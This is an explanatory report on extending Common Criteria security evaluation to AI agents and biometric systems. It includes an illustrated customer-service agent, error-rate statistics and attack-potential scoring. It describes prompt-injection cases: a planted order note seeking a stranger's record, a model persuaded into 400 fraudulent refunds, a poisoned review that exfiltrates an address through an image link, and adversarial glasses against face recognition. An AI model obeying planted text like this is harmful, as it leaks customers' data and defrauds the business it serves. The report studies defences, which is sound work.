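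- **FDP_ACC.2.1** The TSF shall enforce the [Customer Data Policy] on [the model, account records, orders and refunds] and all operations among subjects and objects covered by the SFP.
- **FDP_ACF.1.1** The TSF shall enforce the [Customer Data Policy] to objects based on the following: [for the model, the customer logged in to its session; for a record or order, its owner; for a refund, its order and amount].
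- **FDP_ACF.1.2** The TSF shall enforce the following rules …: [the model may read a record or order if its owner is the customer of the session; the model may refund up to 50 dollars on such an order, to the card that paid for it].
- **FMT_MSA.3.1** The TSF shall enforce the [Customer Data Policy] to provide [restrictive] default values for security attributes …
- **FAU_GEN.1.1** The TSF shall be able to generate audit data of … [all requests under the Customer Data Policy, at the basic level].

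The fifth requirement, FIA_UID.2, has no blanks. The mediator must identify the customer before it does anything else for her.

Several of these choices affect security. The company could have used FDP_ACC.1, which covers only the operations listed in the security target. If the list omitted an operation, such as changing a delivery address, the policy would not apply to it. FDP_ACC.2 requires a policy for every operation between the subjects and objects under the product's control. "Restrictive" defaults mean that a session without a known customer gives access to nothing. At the minimal audit level, Common Criteria requires only successful access requests to be auditable, so a shop could overlook a thousand refused attempts to access other people's records. At the basic level, the log includes refused attempts as well.

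Requirements can also depend on other requirements. FDP_ACF.1 depends on FMT_MSA.3, which depends on requirements about who may change the attributes and what roles exist. Those depend on requirements for management functions and user identification. The audit requirement depends on one for reliable time stamps. The company must include all of these requirements or justify leaving them out. Checking them can expose a question the company forgot, such as who may raise the 50-dollar limit. The shop should give that permission to a named role, not to the model.

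### What the developer hands over at EAL2

EAL2 has nineteen assurance components. Seven concern the security target itself.

*Author's illustration: evidence for the invented agent*

| Component | What the company hands over |
|---|---|
| ASE_INT.1 Introduction | The product's name and version, with a description that places the model outside the security functionality |
| ASE_CCL.1 Conformance claims | A claim of EAL2 under a named edition of the standard, without a protection profile |
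| ASE_SPD.1 Security problem | The threats and the assumptions about the shop |
| ASE_OBJ.2 Objectives | The objectives, with a justification that they counter the threats |
| ASE_ECD.1 Extended components | Definitions of requirements missing from the catalogues; in this case, none |
| ASE_REQ.2 Requirements | The completed requirements, with a justification that they meet the objectives |
| ASE_TSS.1 Summary specification | An explanation of how the mediator meets each functional requirement |
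| ADV_ARC.1 Security architecture | An argument that the model can neither go round the mediator nor tamper with it |
| ADV_FSP.2 Functional specification | A description of each interface to the security functionality, with its parameters, actions and errors |
| ADV_TDS.1 Basic design | A division of the product into subsystems, including the model |
| AGD_PRE.1 Preparation | Instructions for installing the agent and connecting it to the shop's login |
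| AGD_OPE.1 Operation | A manual for the staff who set limits and read the log |
| ALC_CMC.2 Configuration management | A uniquely labelled product and records from the version control system |
| ALC_CMS.2 Configuration list | A list of the product's parts, including the exact version of the model, and of the evaluation documents |
| ALC_DEL.1 Delivery | The procedure for getting an unaltered copy to the shop |
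| ATE_COV.1 Coverage | A table that matches tests to interfaces |
| ATE_FUN.1 Functional tests | Test plans, expected results and actual results |
| ATE_IND.2 Independent tests | The product in a state fit for testing, with the equipment needed to repeat the company's tests |
| AVA_VAN.2 Vulnerability analysis | The product in a state fit for attack |

The architecture description contains most of the argument. It must show that the mediator is the only way out of the sandbox, that the model cannot write to the mediator's memory or rules, and that a malformed request cannot make the mediator crash and fail open. Each argument must hold for any output of the model, so the company can ignore how the model was trained and how often it misbehaves.

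The same assumption makes tests predictable again. Testers can replace the model with a small program that sends whatever requests they choose. Requests for a refund of 50.01 dollars or for a stranger's record must fail every time. The company can write down the expected results in advance, and the laboratory can repeat the tests. The developer still has to test the assembled product, but no verdict on a security claim depends on the model's wording.

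However, a refused request does not by itself show that the rule was enforced. The mediator may have rejected the request for the stranger's record because of the rule or because the database was down. Patel notes that evaluators must confirm that a refusal occurred for the right reason, and advises developers to make products report the reason in a log line or error code. In this product, the mediator should record which rule each rejected request broke.

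The evaluator assumes an attacker with basic attack potential for the vulnerability analysis. According to Patel, this means limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, which is less than many buyers imagine. The evaluator would look for known flaws in the sandbox and in the mediator's libraries, and try malformed requests. If the company had claimed that the model itself refuses improper requests, it would have risked failing this analysis, because writing a manipulative message takes no equipment and little expertise.

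At EAL2, the evaluator does not see the mediator's source code or check security at the development site. The tests cover the external interfaces but not the internal design. Since the mediator is ordinary software, the company could aim for EAL4, but it would pay more, and fewer countries would recognise the extra assurance.

### An attack on paper

An attacker opens a chat from his own account, having added a note to one of his orders. In the note, he poses as the shop's management and tells the agent to open customer 4471's record and read it out. The model follows the note and requests the record. The mediator looks up the record's owner, compares it with the session's customer, and denies the request because they differ. Better notes can give the attacker more control over the model, but they don't change the result of this comparison.

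He then changes his aim. He is a reseller who has bought 20,000 dollars' worth of goods over several years, and he persuades the model that all of them arrived broken. The model requests one 50-dollar refund after another. Each refund is for one of his own orders, goes to the card used for that order and stays within the limit. After 400 requests, he has all his money back and still has the goods. At one request every two seconds, this takes less than 15 minutes. The mediator has worked correctly throughout, and the log contains 400 accurate entries.

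The evaluator might not have noticed the attack, because it violates no claim in the security target. The security target lists as threats a refund on another customer's order and a single refund of more than 50 dollars. Its objectives counter exactly those threats and its requirements meet the objectives, so the links that the evaluator has to check are complete. If the company had described the threat as any refund that the shop would not have granted, the evaluator could have objected that a limit on each refund does not counter it. A careful evaluator might still raise the matter under the existing description.

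Testing the rules one by one would not have exposed the problem either. Patel describes the tests in profile-based evaluations as "a list, not a matrix," because evaluators test each function alone and nobody prescribes tests of how functions combine. In evaluations by assurance level, the developer writes the test plan and the evaluator measures its coverage against the developer's own specification, so the tests will not cover a limit that the specification omits.

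The repair is easy to write. The company adds the customer's total refunds over the past 30 days to the attributes in FDP_ACF.1.1, and fills in the element it had left empty:

- **FDP_ACF.1.4** The TSF shall explicitly deny access … [if the refund would raise the customer's total over the past 30 days above 200 dollars].

Now the fifth refund fails, unless the attacker sends the fourth and fifth requests at the same moment. If the mediator reads the total of 150 dollars for both before it records either, it will approve both and bring the total to 250. The developer has to make the mediator handle each customer's refunds one at a time and test that it does. An attacker with a hundred accounts, each with genuine orders, can still collect 20,000 dollars. A limit for the whole shop would cap that loss too, but the attacker could use it up on purpose so that honest customers have to wait for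 a member of staff.

The certificate thus gives the buyer an upper limit on the damage, which is everything the rules permit. The company can calculate this limit before it asks for an evaluation by assuming that the model will make every permitted request as often as it can. A buyer can do the same from the published security target. If the limit is too high, the company has to tighten the rules. A better model would not lower the limit under this design, because the security claims do not depend on any assumptions about the model.

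Another attack leaks information that the model is allowed to read. Suppose the attacker plants instructions in a product review, and an honest customer asks the agent about the product. The model follows the instructions and adds a picture to its reply. The picture's web address points to the attacker's server and contains the customer's home address, so her browser sends the home address to that server when it loads the picture. The access rules allow the model to read her record but do not control where the content goes afterwards.

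Common Criteria treats this as information flow control, which is covered by separate families, FDP_IFC and FDP_IFF. The company could add a rule that replies may contain only links from a fixed list. The model's choice among those links could still convey information. The catalogue has further components for such hidden channels, from limiting their capacity to ruling them out, but the mediator would need a far more elaborate design to meet the strictest ones.

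### CaMeL and the cost of tighter control

The best-known experiment with this kind of design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It controls both access and information flow. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails but cannot call tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before every action. Text in an email can therefore supply a value, such as a date, but cannot add a step to the program.

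Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with what they call provable security, against 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. The first version of the paper reported 67 per cent, so the loss of usefulness depends a good deal on the implementation. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens in the typical task, because the models must write and sometimes correct programs.

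The loss of seven percentage points is modest for a company that handles other people's money, but a particular shop's loss may differ from the benchmark's. CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks in which the contents of a document determine the next step. Somebody also has to write the policies. If they are too strict, the system will keep asking users for approval, and users who approve everything give little protection. The "provable" security covers only the rules that the interpreter enforces, not policies that someone forgot to write, as with the 400 refunds.

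CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In the invented shop, the customer may be the attacker, so separating his request from untrusted documents would not have stopped the first two attacks. The mediator's rules on ownership and amounts are still necessary. CaMeL's data tracking would help mainly with the planted review, where an honest customer is exposed to malicious text.

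Later work strengthens the case for conventional software as the last line of defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are messages that make a model ignore its safety training. Many of the defences relied on special prompts, further training or a second model as a filter. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. These results suggest that a certificate should not depend on the model recognising an attack, but they don't measure mediators, which can have flaws of their own.

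### The part that customers care about

An obvious objection to this approach is that the evaluation leaves out the AI agent's conversation, which is what a shop buys it for. The evaluator does not establish whether the agent gives correct answers, treats customers decently or can be persuaded to say absurd things, yet the certificate carries the name of the whole product.

Leaving AI functions outside an evaluation has already caused confusion. On 4 March 2025 the firewall maker Clavister announced that its latest "AI-powered" software, cOS Core 15, had received a certificate at EAL4+. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the AI functions were not themselves part of the security target. This does not suggest that the evaluation was faulty, but a buyer who read only the first announcement could easily have believed that a laboratory had examined the AI, and the higher assurance level would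 have made the mistake worse. Certificates for conventional products have also long been criticised for evaluation boundaries that leave out what customers rely on.

Leaving the model out of the claims is defensible because a language model's answers and its actions need different safeguards. No one can currently guarantee that a model will resist every manipulation, but a laboratory can check a program that compares two customer numbers. If that program works, it protects the shop from the theft of records and from excessive refunds even when the model fails, and the shop can replace the model without weakening the protection. Leaving the model out is also more honest than making a claim that the evidence cannot support. The company should then state the exclusion on the first page of the security target and in its advertising, to avoid the kind of misunderstanding that Clavister's first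 announcement allowed.

This reply is strong only where most of the possible harm passes through actions that software can check, as it does for refunds. It is weaker when the agent tells a customer that she has no right to return a faulty heater, or when a planted review leads the agent to recommend a fraudster's telephone number, because the mediator sees only text that the agent is allowed to send. An agent that gives medical advice might take no checkable actions. A mediator could protect the patients' files, but for the advice itself the developer would need the kind of requirements described in Nielson's first route.

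## How Common Criteria tests biometric systems, which make statistical errors

Nielson's first route, a functional requirement that limits a component's error rate, has a precedent in Common Criteria. Phones that unlock by fingerprint or face sometimes make recognition errors, and Common Criteria has had published limits on their error rates since 2020.

When the owner sets up such a phone, it captures images of her finger and stores a template, which is a set of features extracted from those images. At each later attempt, the phone calculates how similar the new image is to the template and unlocks if the score is above a threshold. The score varies because her finger may be wet or at an angle. The phone can therefore accept a stranger (a false accept) or reject its owner (a false reject). If the manufacturer raises the threshold, the phone makes fewer false accepts but more false rejects.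 In face recognition, a neural network trained on a large collection of faces usually does the comparison.

### Error limits as functional requirements

The general standard for evaluating biometric systems is ISO/IEC 19989. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, adds functional requirements to the catalogue in ISO/IEC 15408 and steps to the evaluation methodology. Part 2 covers recognition performance, meaning the errors a system makes with genuine fingers and faces. Part 3 covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor an artefact such as a printed face or a false finger. The standard dates from 2020. A joint working group had reached the second working draft of a new Part 1 by March 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025).

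The actual limits for phones are in a module that extends the protection profile for mobile devices. Its author is the Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), a group of BIO-iTC members from certification bodies, laboratories, manufacturers and universities. The group dated version 2.0 February 2025 and proposed a revision in January 2026, BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), which contains these limits:

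| Event | Highest rate a manufacturer may claim | Confidence required | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone accepts a stranger's own finger or face | 0.01 per cent | At least 80 per cent | The developer |
| The phone rejects its owner | 5 per cent | At least 80 per cent | The developer |
| The phone accepts an artefact, lowest test level | 15 per cent | None stated | The evaluator |
| The phone accepts an artefact, higher test levels | 7 per cent | None stated | The evaluator |

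The limit on false rejects is necessary because a phone that rejected everyone would never accept a stranger.

Manufacturers can choose to measure either the false match rate, which covers single attempts, or the false accept rate, which covers whole transactions. If a phone allows five attempts before it requires a password, a transaction includes all five. A stranger with a 0.01 per cent chance of being accepted at each attempt would have a chance of nearly 0.05 per cent over five independent attempts. Two phones with the same figure in their security targets may therefore differ almost fivefold in how likely they are to accept a stranger.

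### Why 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials

Suppose a phone wrongly accepts strangers at an unknown rate *p*. If *n* strangers try it independently, the probability that it rejects them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a test without errors would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound, and the biometric documents call the method the "rule of 3". To support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without an error.

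A single error raises the 95 per cent bound considerably, to about 4.74/*n*. At that error rate, a test would have a 5 per cent chance of producing one error or none.

*Author's calculation: 95 per cent upper bounds for independent trials*

| Errors observed | Upper bound | Bound after 30,000 trials | Trials needed to claim 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 |
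| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/*n* | 1 in 2,900 | 105,100 |

The developer should decide on the number of trials, and on any extension, before starting. After one error in 30,000 trials, a developer could run another 17,400 and claim success if they produce no more errors, but extending the test only when it fails gives the phone another chance to pass. A phone whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the original test 5 per cent of the time, and about 7.6 per cent of the time with this extension.

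The test is also strict for good phones. Even a phone with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, would produce at least one error in about a quarter of such tests.

BIO-iTC refers developers to the 95 per cent rule but accepts 80 per cent confidence. At 80 per cent, about 16,100 trials without an error are enough, roughly half the number needed at 95 per cent. A buyer comparing two phones therefore needs to know both the claimed error rate and the confidence level.

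### A test with 174 people

A developer is unlikely to recruit 30,000 pairs of strangers, but a much smaller group can suffice. Common Criteria's instructions for evaluators, *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022), give an example in which each person enrols an index finger and a thumb, and a transaction consists of up to five attempts. The developer compares every person's samples with every other person's templates, so 174 people give 174 × 173 = 30,102 impostor transactions.

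This count treats Anna's finger against Ben's template and Ben's finger against Anna's template as separate trials. Developers may count both only if the two comparisons can give different results. If the two results are always the same, each pair counts once, and the developer needs 246 people.

The same 174 people also test for false rejects, with one transaction each. The phone can reject up to five of them and still pass. Five is 2.9 per cent of the group, but the upper bound on the false reject rate at 80 per cent confidence is 4.5 per cent, just within the limit. A developer who measures single attempts needs only 78 people, because each provides five samples.

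The 30,102 transactions are not independent, since each person takes part in 346 of them. Common Criteria allows the method because experts commonly regard the statistical loss as acceptable. This is reasonable for estimating the average error rate over all pairs of people, but the test gives much less information about unusual individuals. A few people might have fingerprints that the phone easily confuses with others. If none of the 174 people tested does, the rule of 3 shows only that such people make up less than about 1.7 per cent of the population. The average error rate could therefore be very low even if one owner in a hundred had a poorly protected phone.

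Evaluators rely solely on the developer's performance report instead of repeating this test, and check that the report's method was objective and repeatable. The report must give the participants' age, sex and ethnic background, how the developer recruited them, the test conditions and the number of excluded samples. Developers may recruit their own employees if they disclose it. The report will usually be confidential, so a buyer sees the claimed rate without the evidence for it.

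The justification for this under Common Criteria is that the feature has a limited use. The phone restricts failed attempts, and the module covers only unlocking. For payments and online banking, BIO-iTC wants a separate profile with a higher assurance level. An AI developer who cited the phone as a precedent for a model that handles bank transfers would be citing it for a use that BIO-iTC excluded.

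### Printed faces and false fingers

A biometric system with a low false accept rate may still accept a copy of the owner's fingerprint. Evaluators test for this separately, with artefacts they make themselves. BIO-iTC maintains "toolboxes" of recipes for these tests, drawn from published research and its members' experience, which cover eyes, faces, fingerprints and veins. Evaluators must perform every test for the relevant type of recognition without changes, so that the verdict does not depend on how good a laboratory is at devising fakes.

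After these fixed tests, the evaluators have up to a week to improve on the recipes. They concentrate on the artefacts that worked best, and may change the materials, copy a different person's features or practise holding the artefact at a better angle. The phone fails if it accepts an artefact more often than the claimed limit and the evaluators can reliably reproduce the result. If they find a new kind of artefact in the literature, they must report it to BIO-iTC and wait for a new version of the toolbox, which usually takes no more than two weeks.

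At the lowest test level, a phone may accept an artefact in 15 per cent of tries, 1,500 times the limit for strangers who use their own fingers. If the manufacturer measures this rate per attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with five tries has a 56 per cent chance of getting in at the 15 per cent limit and a 30 per cent chance at the 7 per cent limit.

The artefact tests are also optional, because a manufacturer may select "no PAD" (no presentation attack detection) and still conform to the module. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for sign-in standards, requires the tests in its separate certification programme. According to Idiap, a Swiss research institute, a product must stay below a limit for each of false accepts, false rejects and accepted artefacts. The artefacts have included deepfake videos since 2023, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements*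 (2025).

An attacker may also bypass the sensor and feed a false image directly into the software. BIO-iTC's higher test levels do not focus on these injection attacks. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 reported that by March 2025 the joint working group had begun a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25456, for detecting them.

### Error rates for a language model

The biometric documents cover fingers and faces, so applying them to language models is an inference. The bound is the easiest part to transfer, because its calculation does not depend on how a component works or whether its answers vary.

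The company that sells the customer-service agent could draw 30,000 messages at random from a year of real conversations and send each to the agent once. If no reply contains another customer's address, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such messages cause a leak. The company would also need a limit on wrongly refused requests, because an agent that refused every request would pass the leak test.

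An agent that receives a million messages a month could meet this claim and still leak nearly a hundred addresses. If the program that checks the replies misses half the leaks, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the company writes its own test messages, for example 300 basic requests in 100 wordings each, it has 30,000 messages but only 300 independent chances to discover that some type of request causes a leak. The bound for new types of request is then about 1 per cent, for the same reason that 174 people reveal little about unusual fingerprints.

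The bound fails against an attacker who adapts. It assumes that the test messages and the later real ones come from the same population and are chosen without regard to earlier results, but an attacker studies each refusal, changes the wording and reuses whatever works. A backdoor could also go undetected through all 30,000 ordinary messages, because none of them contains the trigger.

Biometric evaluations use separate artefact tests to cover prepared attackers. Evaluators could test a language model in a similar way, by running a shared collection of attacks and then spending a week trying to improve on them. This would be useful, but I expect it would give weaker evidence than the tests on phones.

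A phone thief needs the phone, a copy of the owner's biometric features and a fake good enough to work within the few attempts allowed before the phone requires a password. Someone attacking an online model can open new accounts or practise on a similar model at home, and can send a working prompt to thousands of others within minutes. Developers can also train a model to refuse published attacks without making it much better at resisting new ones.

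Deciding what counts as an error is also difficult. In a fingerprint test, the developer knows whose finger is on the sensor, so every result is either right or wrong. Open-ended tasks have no agreed answer, so one reviewer may accept the agent's advice about a faulty heater while another finds it misleading because it omits a deadline. If reviewers disagree about 2 per cent of replies, a claimed error rate of 0.01 per cent has no clear meaning, however many replies they read.

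Error limits therefore suit narrow events that a program or a careful reader can recognise every time. The company could plant invented addresses in the test accounts and search the replies for them, including in altered or encoded forms. Before setting a limit for the quality of advice, it would need a written definition of a wrong answer that independent reviewers apply in the same way, and it would have to measure how often they disagree.

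## ISO's projects to extend Common Criteria to AI

WG 3, the ISO/IEC working group responsible for the Common Criteria, has two projects on extending the standard to AI. One addresses the lack of a class of requirements for AI in the standard's catalogue. Without one, a company that wanted to include an error limit for a language model in a security target would have to write its own requirement. The other project addresses how evaluators decide which attacks on a model are easy enough to count against it. WG 3 is also studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation suits AI.

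### Two drafts and a study

In April 2024, WG 3 began studying the evaluation of AI, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement to CCUF, Kunming, September 2025* (2025). That work led to two projects.

ISO/IEC 26160 would explain how the existing assurance requirements, and the evaluator's steps in the evaluation methodology, apply to AI. At EAL4, for example, the developer provides the source code of the security functionality, and the document could clarify whether a neural network's weights count as source code. According to ISO's summary, the document also "considers" a new class of functional requirements for AI, so it is unclear whether the final text will include one.

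ISO/IEC 25959 would adapt the scoring of attack potential to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It deals mainly with image recognition for uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance.

| Work | Intended result | Start | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 26160 | Notes on applying assurance requirements and evaluator steps to AI; possibly a class of functional requirements | February 2026 | First working draft due in June |
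| ISO/IEC 25959 | A points table for attacks on deep learning | September 2025 | Revised working draft due in June |
| PWI 25543 | A study of products that do not fit the present concept of a target of evaluation | By September 2025 | Extended in March for six months |

The start dates of the projects come from the German standards body, in DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 26160* and DIN's *ISO/IEC WD 25959*.

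Neither draft is public, but outsiders can read the summaries and the original proposal for 25959. In its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 arranged to circulate both drafts to its experts, who had until 31 July to comment. In June, both projects were still at ISO's preparatory stage, which comes before the committee draft, the draft international standard and final approval.

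WG 3 planned its next meeting, online, for September or October 2026. The latest decisions it appears to have published are from March. The editor of 25959 spoke at the International Common Criteria Conference on 1 October. According to the abstract, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology (C31c)* (2026), the editors were still developing attack scenarios, and the talk would also cover threats to language models and agents. The editors may propose a further project to try out their scores on a model target of evaluation, so the scores have apparently not been tested in practice.

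### Guidance on threats in ISO/IEC 27090

Another group, WG 4, which deals with security controls and services, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) dates the final draft to June 2026, and BSI, the British standards body, lists a national version, *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). According to *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*, a page by the reseller PECB, an earlier draft offers guidance to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers the consequences of security threats throughout an AI system's life and ways to detect and mitigate them.

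That scope does not require a target of evaluation, an independent laboratory or a verdict. A company that makes a door lock with face recognition could learn from such guidance that printed patterns can deceive a neural network, and add a countermeasure. Judging whether the countermeasure is good enough requires evaluation criteria, so the company could follow all the guidance and still fail an evaluation. Evaluators may also find the guidance useful as a list of threats to compare with those in the company's security target.

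### Five factors and one sum

Evaluators use attack potential, the effort an attack requires, to decide whether a successful attack should fail the product. The final draft of the 2022 evaluation methodology (ISO/IEC, 2022) divides this effort into five factors and assigns points to each. The attacker's motivation gets no points of its own because, except at the extremes, its strength is a poor indicator of how probable an attack is.

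| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises monthly from two months to six; 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several different fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted, such as documents under a non-disclosure agreement 3; sensitive 7; critical, known to a few individuals 11 |
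| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0; less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product 1; less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples 4; more than that 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-made or tightly controlled 7; several such types 9 |

Evaluators first list the attacks that are possible in the product's intended environment. They estimate the points for each attack and, where necessary, test whether it works. They then look up the point total of only those attacks that succeeded.

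| Sum | Attack potential needed | Highest assurance level still open to the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | EAL7 |

A product fails if a single attack within or below the claimed band succeeds. In ISO/IEC's example, a product is claimed to withstand attackers with high potential, but it fails because an attack rated at 21 points succeeds. The same attack would not have stopped it from passing with a claim of moderate. A successful attack above the claimed band counts as a residual vulnerability, so a certified product may contain a weakness that its evaluators know how to exploit.

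For simple mechanisms, evaluators can calculate much of the effort an attack requires. ISO/IEC describes terminals that anyone can approach, with a code of at least four different digits. There are 5,040 four-digit codes of this kind, or 5,026 without rising and falling sequences like 3456. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. Trying every code takes at most 84 hours, which scores 1 point. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so these add no points. Even if the evaluator adds 4 points for several days of access, the total is 5, and the terminal fails at every level.

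Few attacks on neural networks allow such a calculation. ISO/IEC warns that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology.

### A printed pattern at an office door

Suppose an office door opens when a camera recognises an employee's face. An attacker wants to print a pattern on paper glasses that makes the neural network misidentify him as an employee.

He buys the same model of lock and registers a friend's face as the employee's. He uses published face recognition networks to compute a pattern that makes his face resemble his friend's, then prints it and tries it on the lock. The first versions fail because the printer changes the colours and the pattern distorts when he turns his head. After five weeks he has a version that works, and a script that produces a new pattern from any two photographs.

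Repeating the attack is much easier, because someone else can download the script, add a photograph from the office's website, print the glasses the same afternoon and walk to the door.

*Author's illustration: the points are estimates for an invented attack*

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it with the script |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five weeks: 7 | Less than a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
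| Knowledge of the lock | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | One lock to practise on, a few minutes at the door: 1 | A few minutes at the door: 1 |
| Equipment | Several rented graphics processors: 4 | Home computer and printer: 0 |
| Sum | 18, moderate | 1, basic |

ISO/IEC's table gives one sum for the whole attack path, from finding the weakness to exploiting it. The first attacker's visit to the office adds only a few minutes to his five weeks, so the sum remains 18. The lock could still pass at EAL4 but not at EAL5.

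Once the script is online, an attack on the lock by anyone else scores 1 point. ISO/IEC recognises that freely distributed tools can replace expertise, so an evaluator who finds the script should use the lower score, and the lock then fails at every level. If the script appears after certification, the certificate still reflects the higher score. This matters more for digital attacks than for many physical ones, because a script can be copied with no effort, while a burglar who learns to drill open a lock still has to drill each door.

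The higher score also depends on the evaluator's judgment. Graphics processors are easy to rent, so another evaluator might class them as standard equipment and arrive at 14, which is still moderate. If that evaluator also thought a proficient programmer could have adapted published code, the score would be 11 and the lock would fail at EAL4. Two competent laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how skilled an attacker would need to be.

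The table has no row for an attack's success rate. If the glasses work one time in five and the lock allows five independent attempts, the attacker has a 67 per cent chance of getting in, but the attack would score the same 18 points if the glasses worked every time. ISO/IEC lets evaluators depart from the calculated rating when an attack depends on an unlikely chance, but gives no formula for the adjustment. A guard would probably stop a visitor in brightly patterned paper glasses, so the evaluator could treat the attack as impossible in the intended surroundings, but the security target would have to state that a guard is always present.

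*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning in autonomous vehicles, has users interpret four values separately instead of adding them up, on the grounds that no single value can represent the attacker's effort. This preserves the difference between an attack that takes months and one that requires rare equipment. But a certification body has to decide whether the product passes, and without a sum it would need another rule for combining the values.

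### A points table for deep learning

The proposal for 25959 responds to the growth of research on attacking neural networks. Evaluators have to search public sources for weaknesses that may affect a product, and there are now too many papers for them to read. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959* gives the number of papers from 2022 to 2024 with certain terms in their titles. "Buffer overflow", a classic software flaw, appears in 57. "Adversarial attacks", which use inputs altered to deceive a model, appears in about 2,750, "poisoning attacks" in 613 and "deep learning privacy" in 568. An evaluator who spent 15 minutes on each of the AI papers would need nearly six months, while a low-assurance evaluation should take only a few months in total.

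The proposers want evaluators to use attack potential as a filter and skip papers on attacks that need more effort than the claimed level. The general table is too vague for this. Its entries would have to use the terms researchers use to describe their attacks, such as computing time on graphics processors, the number of queries to the model and how visible the alteration is. It should also distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internal details, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only observe its answers. The smart-card industry already has its own adjusted tables. The proposers also promise guidance on matching the four levels of attack potential to the three assurance levels in EU law.

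BSI gives an example for each of three levels of risk. For personal use without security implications, evaluators would concentrate on black-box attacks by people who know little about deep learning. They would leave out attacks that train a model to generate a deceptive pattern. For an automated checkout that recognises groceries, they would try printed stickers that make an expensive item look like a cheap one, and spend little time on attacks that work only on digital images. For autonomous driving, they would assume the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences, and would try to make promising digital attacks work under real lighting and from different camera angles.

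This filter would save a lot of reading, but it could also remove easy attacks. White-box knowledge is hard to get only if the manufacturer keeps its model secret. Many products contain a published network, and an attacker who recognises it can download the weights, which scores 0 points. ISO/IEC already treats a public design as public knowledge. The new table should apply the same rule to each product instead of treating all white-box attacks as difficult.

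### Attackers with AI tools

ISO/IEC describes attackers as persons with different amounts of skill, so it is unclear how to score a layman whose AI tool can write and test an attack. The existing rules mostly cover this case. Factors can replace one another, and evaluators should use the lowest-scoring combination. They would therefore score the skill the person still needs, not the skill of the tool, and count access to the tool as equipment. A subscription that anyone can buy scores 0 points, while a model available only to selected organisations might score 4 or 7.

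No new factor is needed, but older estimates of time and expertise may be too high. The effect on a rating depends on how much of the sum came from those two factors.

*Author's illustration: points in the order time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity, equipment; the effect of AI tools is an assumption*

| Attack | Without AI tools | With AI tools | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses at the office door | 7 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 18 | Ten days, proficient attacker: 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10 | The lock no longer passes at EAL4 |
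| A flaw in a program with public source code | 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 23 | Two weeks, proficient attacker: 2 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 5 | The program passed at EAL5 and now fails at every level |
| Reading a secret key from a smart-card chip | 7 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 7 = 31 | One month, proficient attacker: 4 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 7 = 25 | The card still passes at every level, with no points to spare |

The program with public source code loses the most because almost all its protection came from the time and skill needed to attack it. An online AI model is in a similar position, since an attacker can reach it from home with ordinary equipment. The chip is better protected because an AI tool doesn't supply the manufacturer's confidential design or a laboratory for opening the card.

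The same proportional speedup removes more points for time from a long attack than from a short one. Cutting a four-month attack to one month removes 9 points, whereas cutting a four-day attack to one day removes 1. An attacker can also run many copies of an AI tool at once. ISO/IEC counts hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment, so an attacker who used such a network to shorten a search from six months to a week could reduce the total by a net 12 points.

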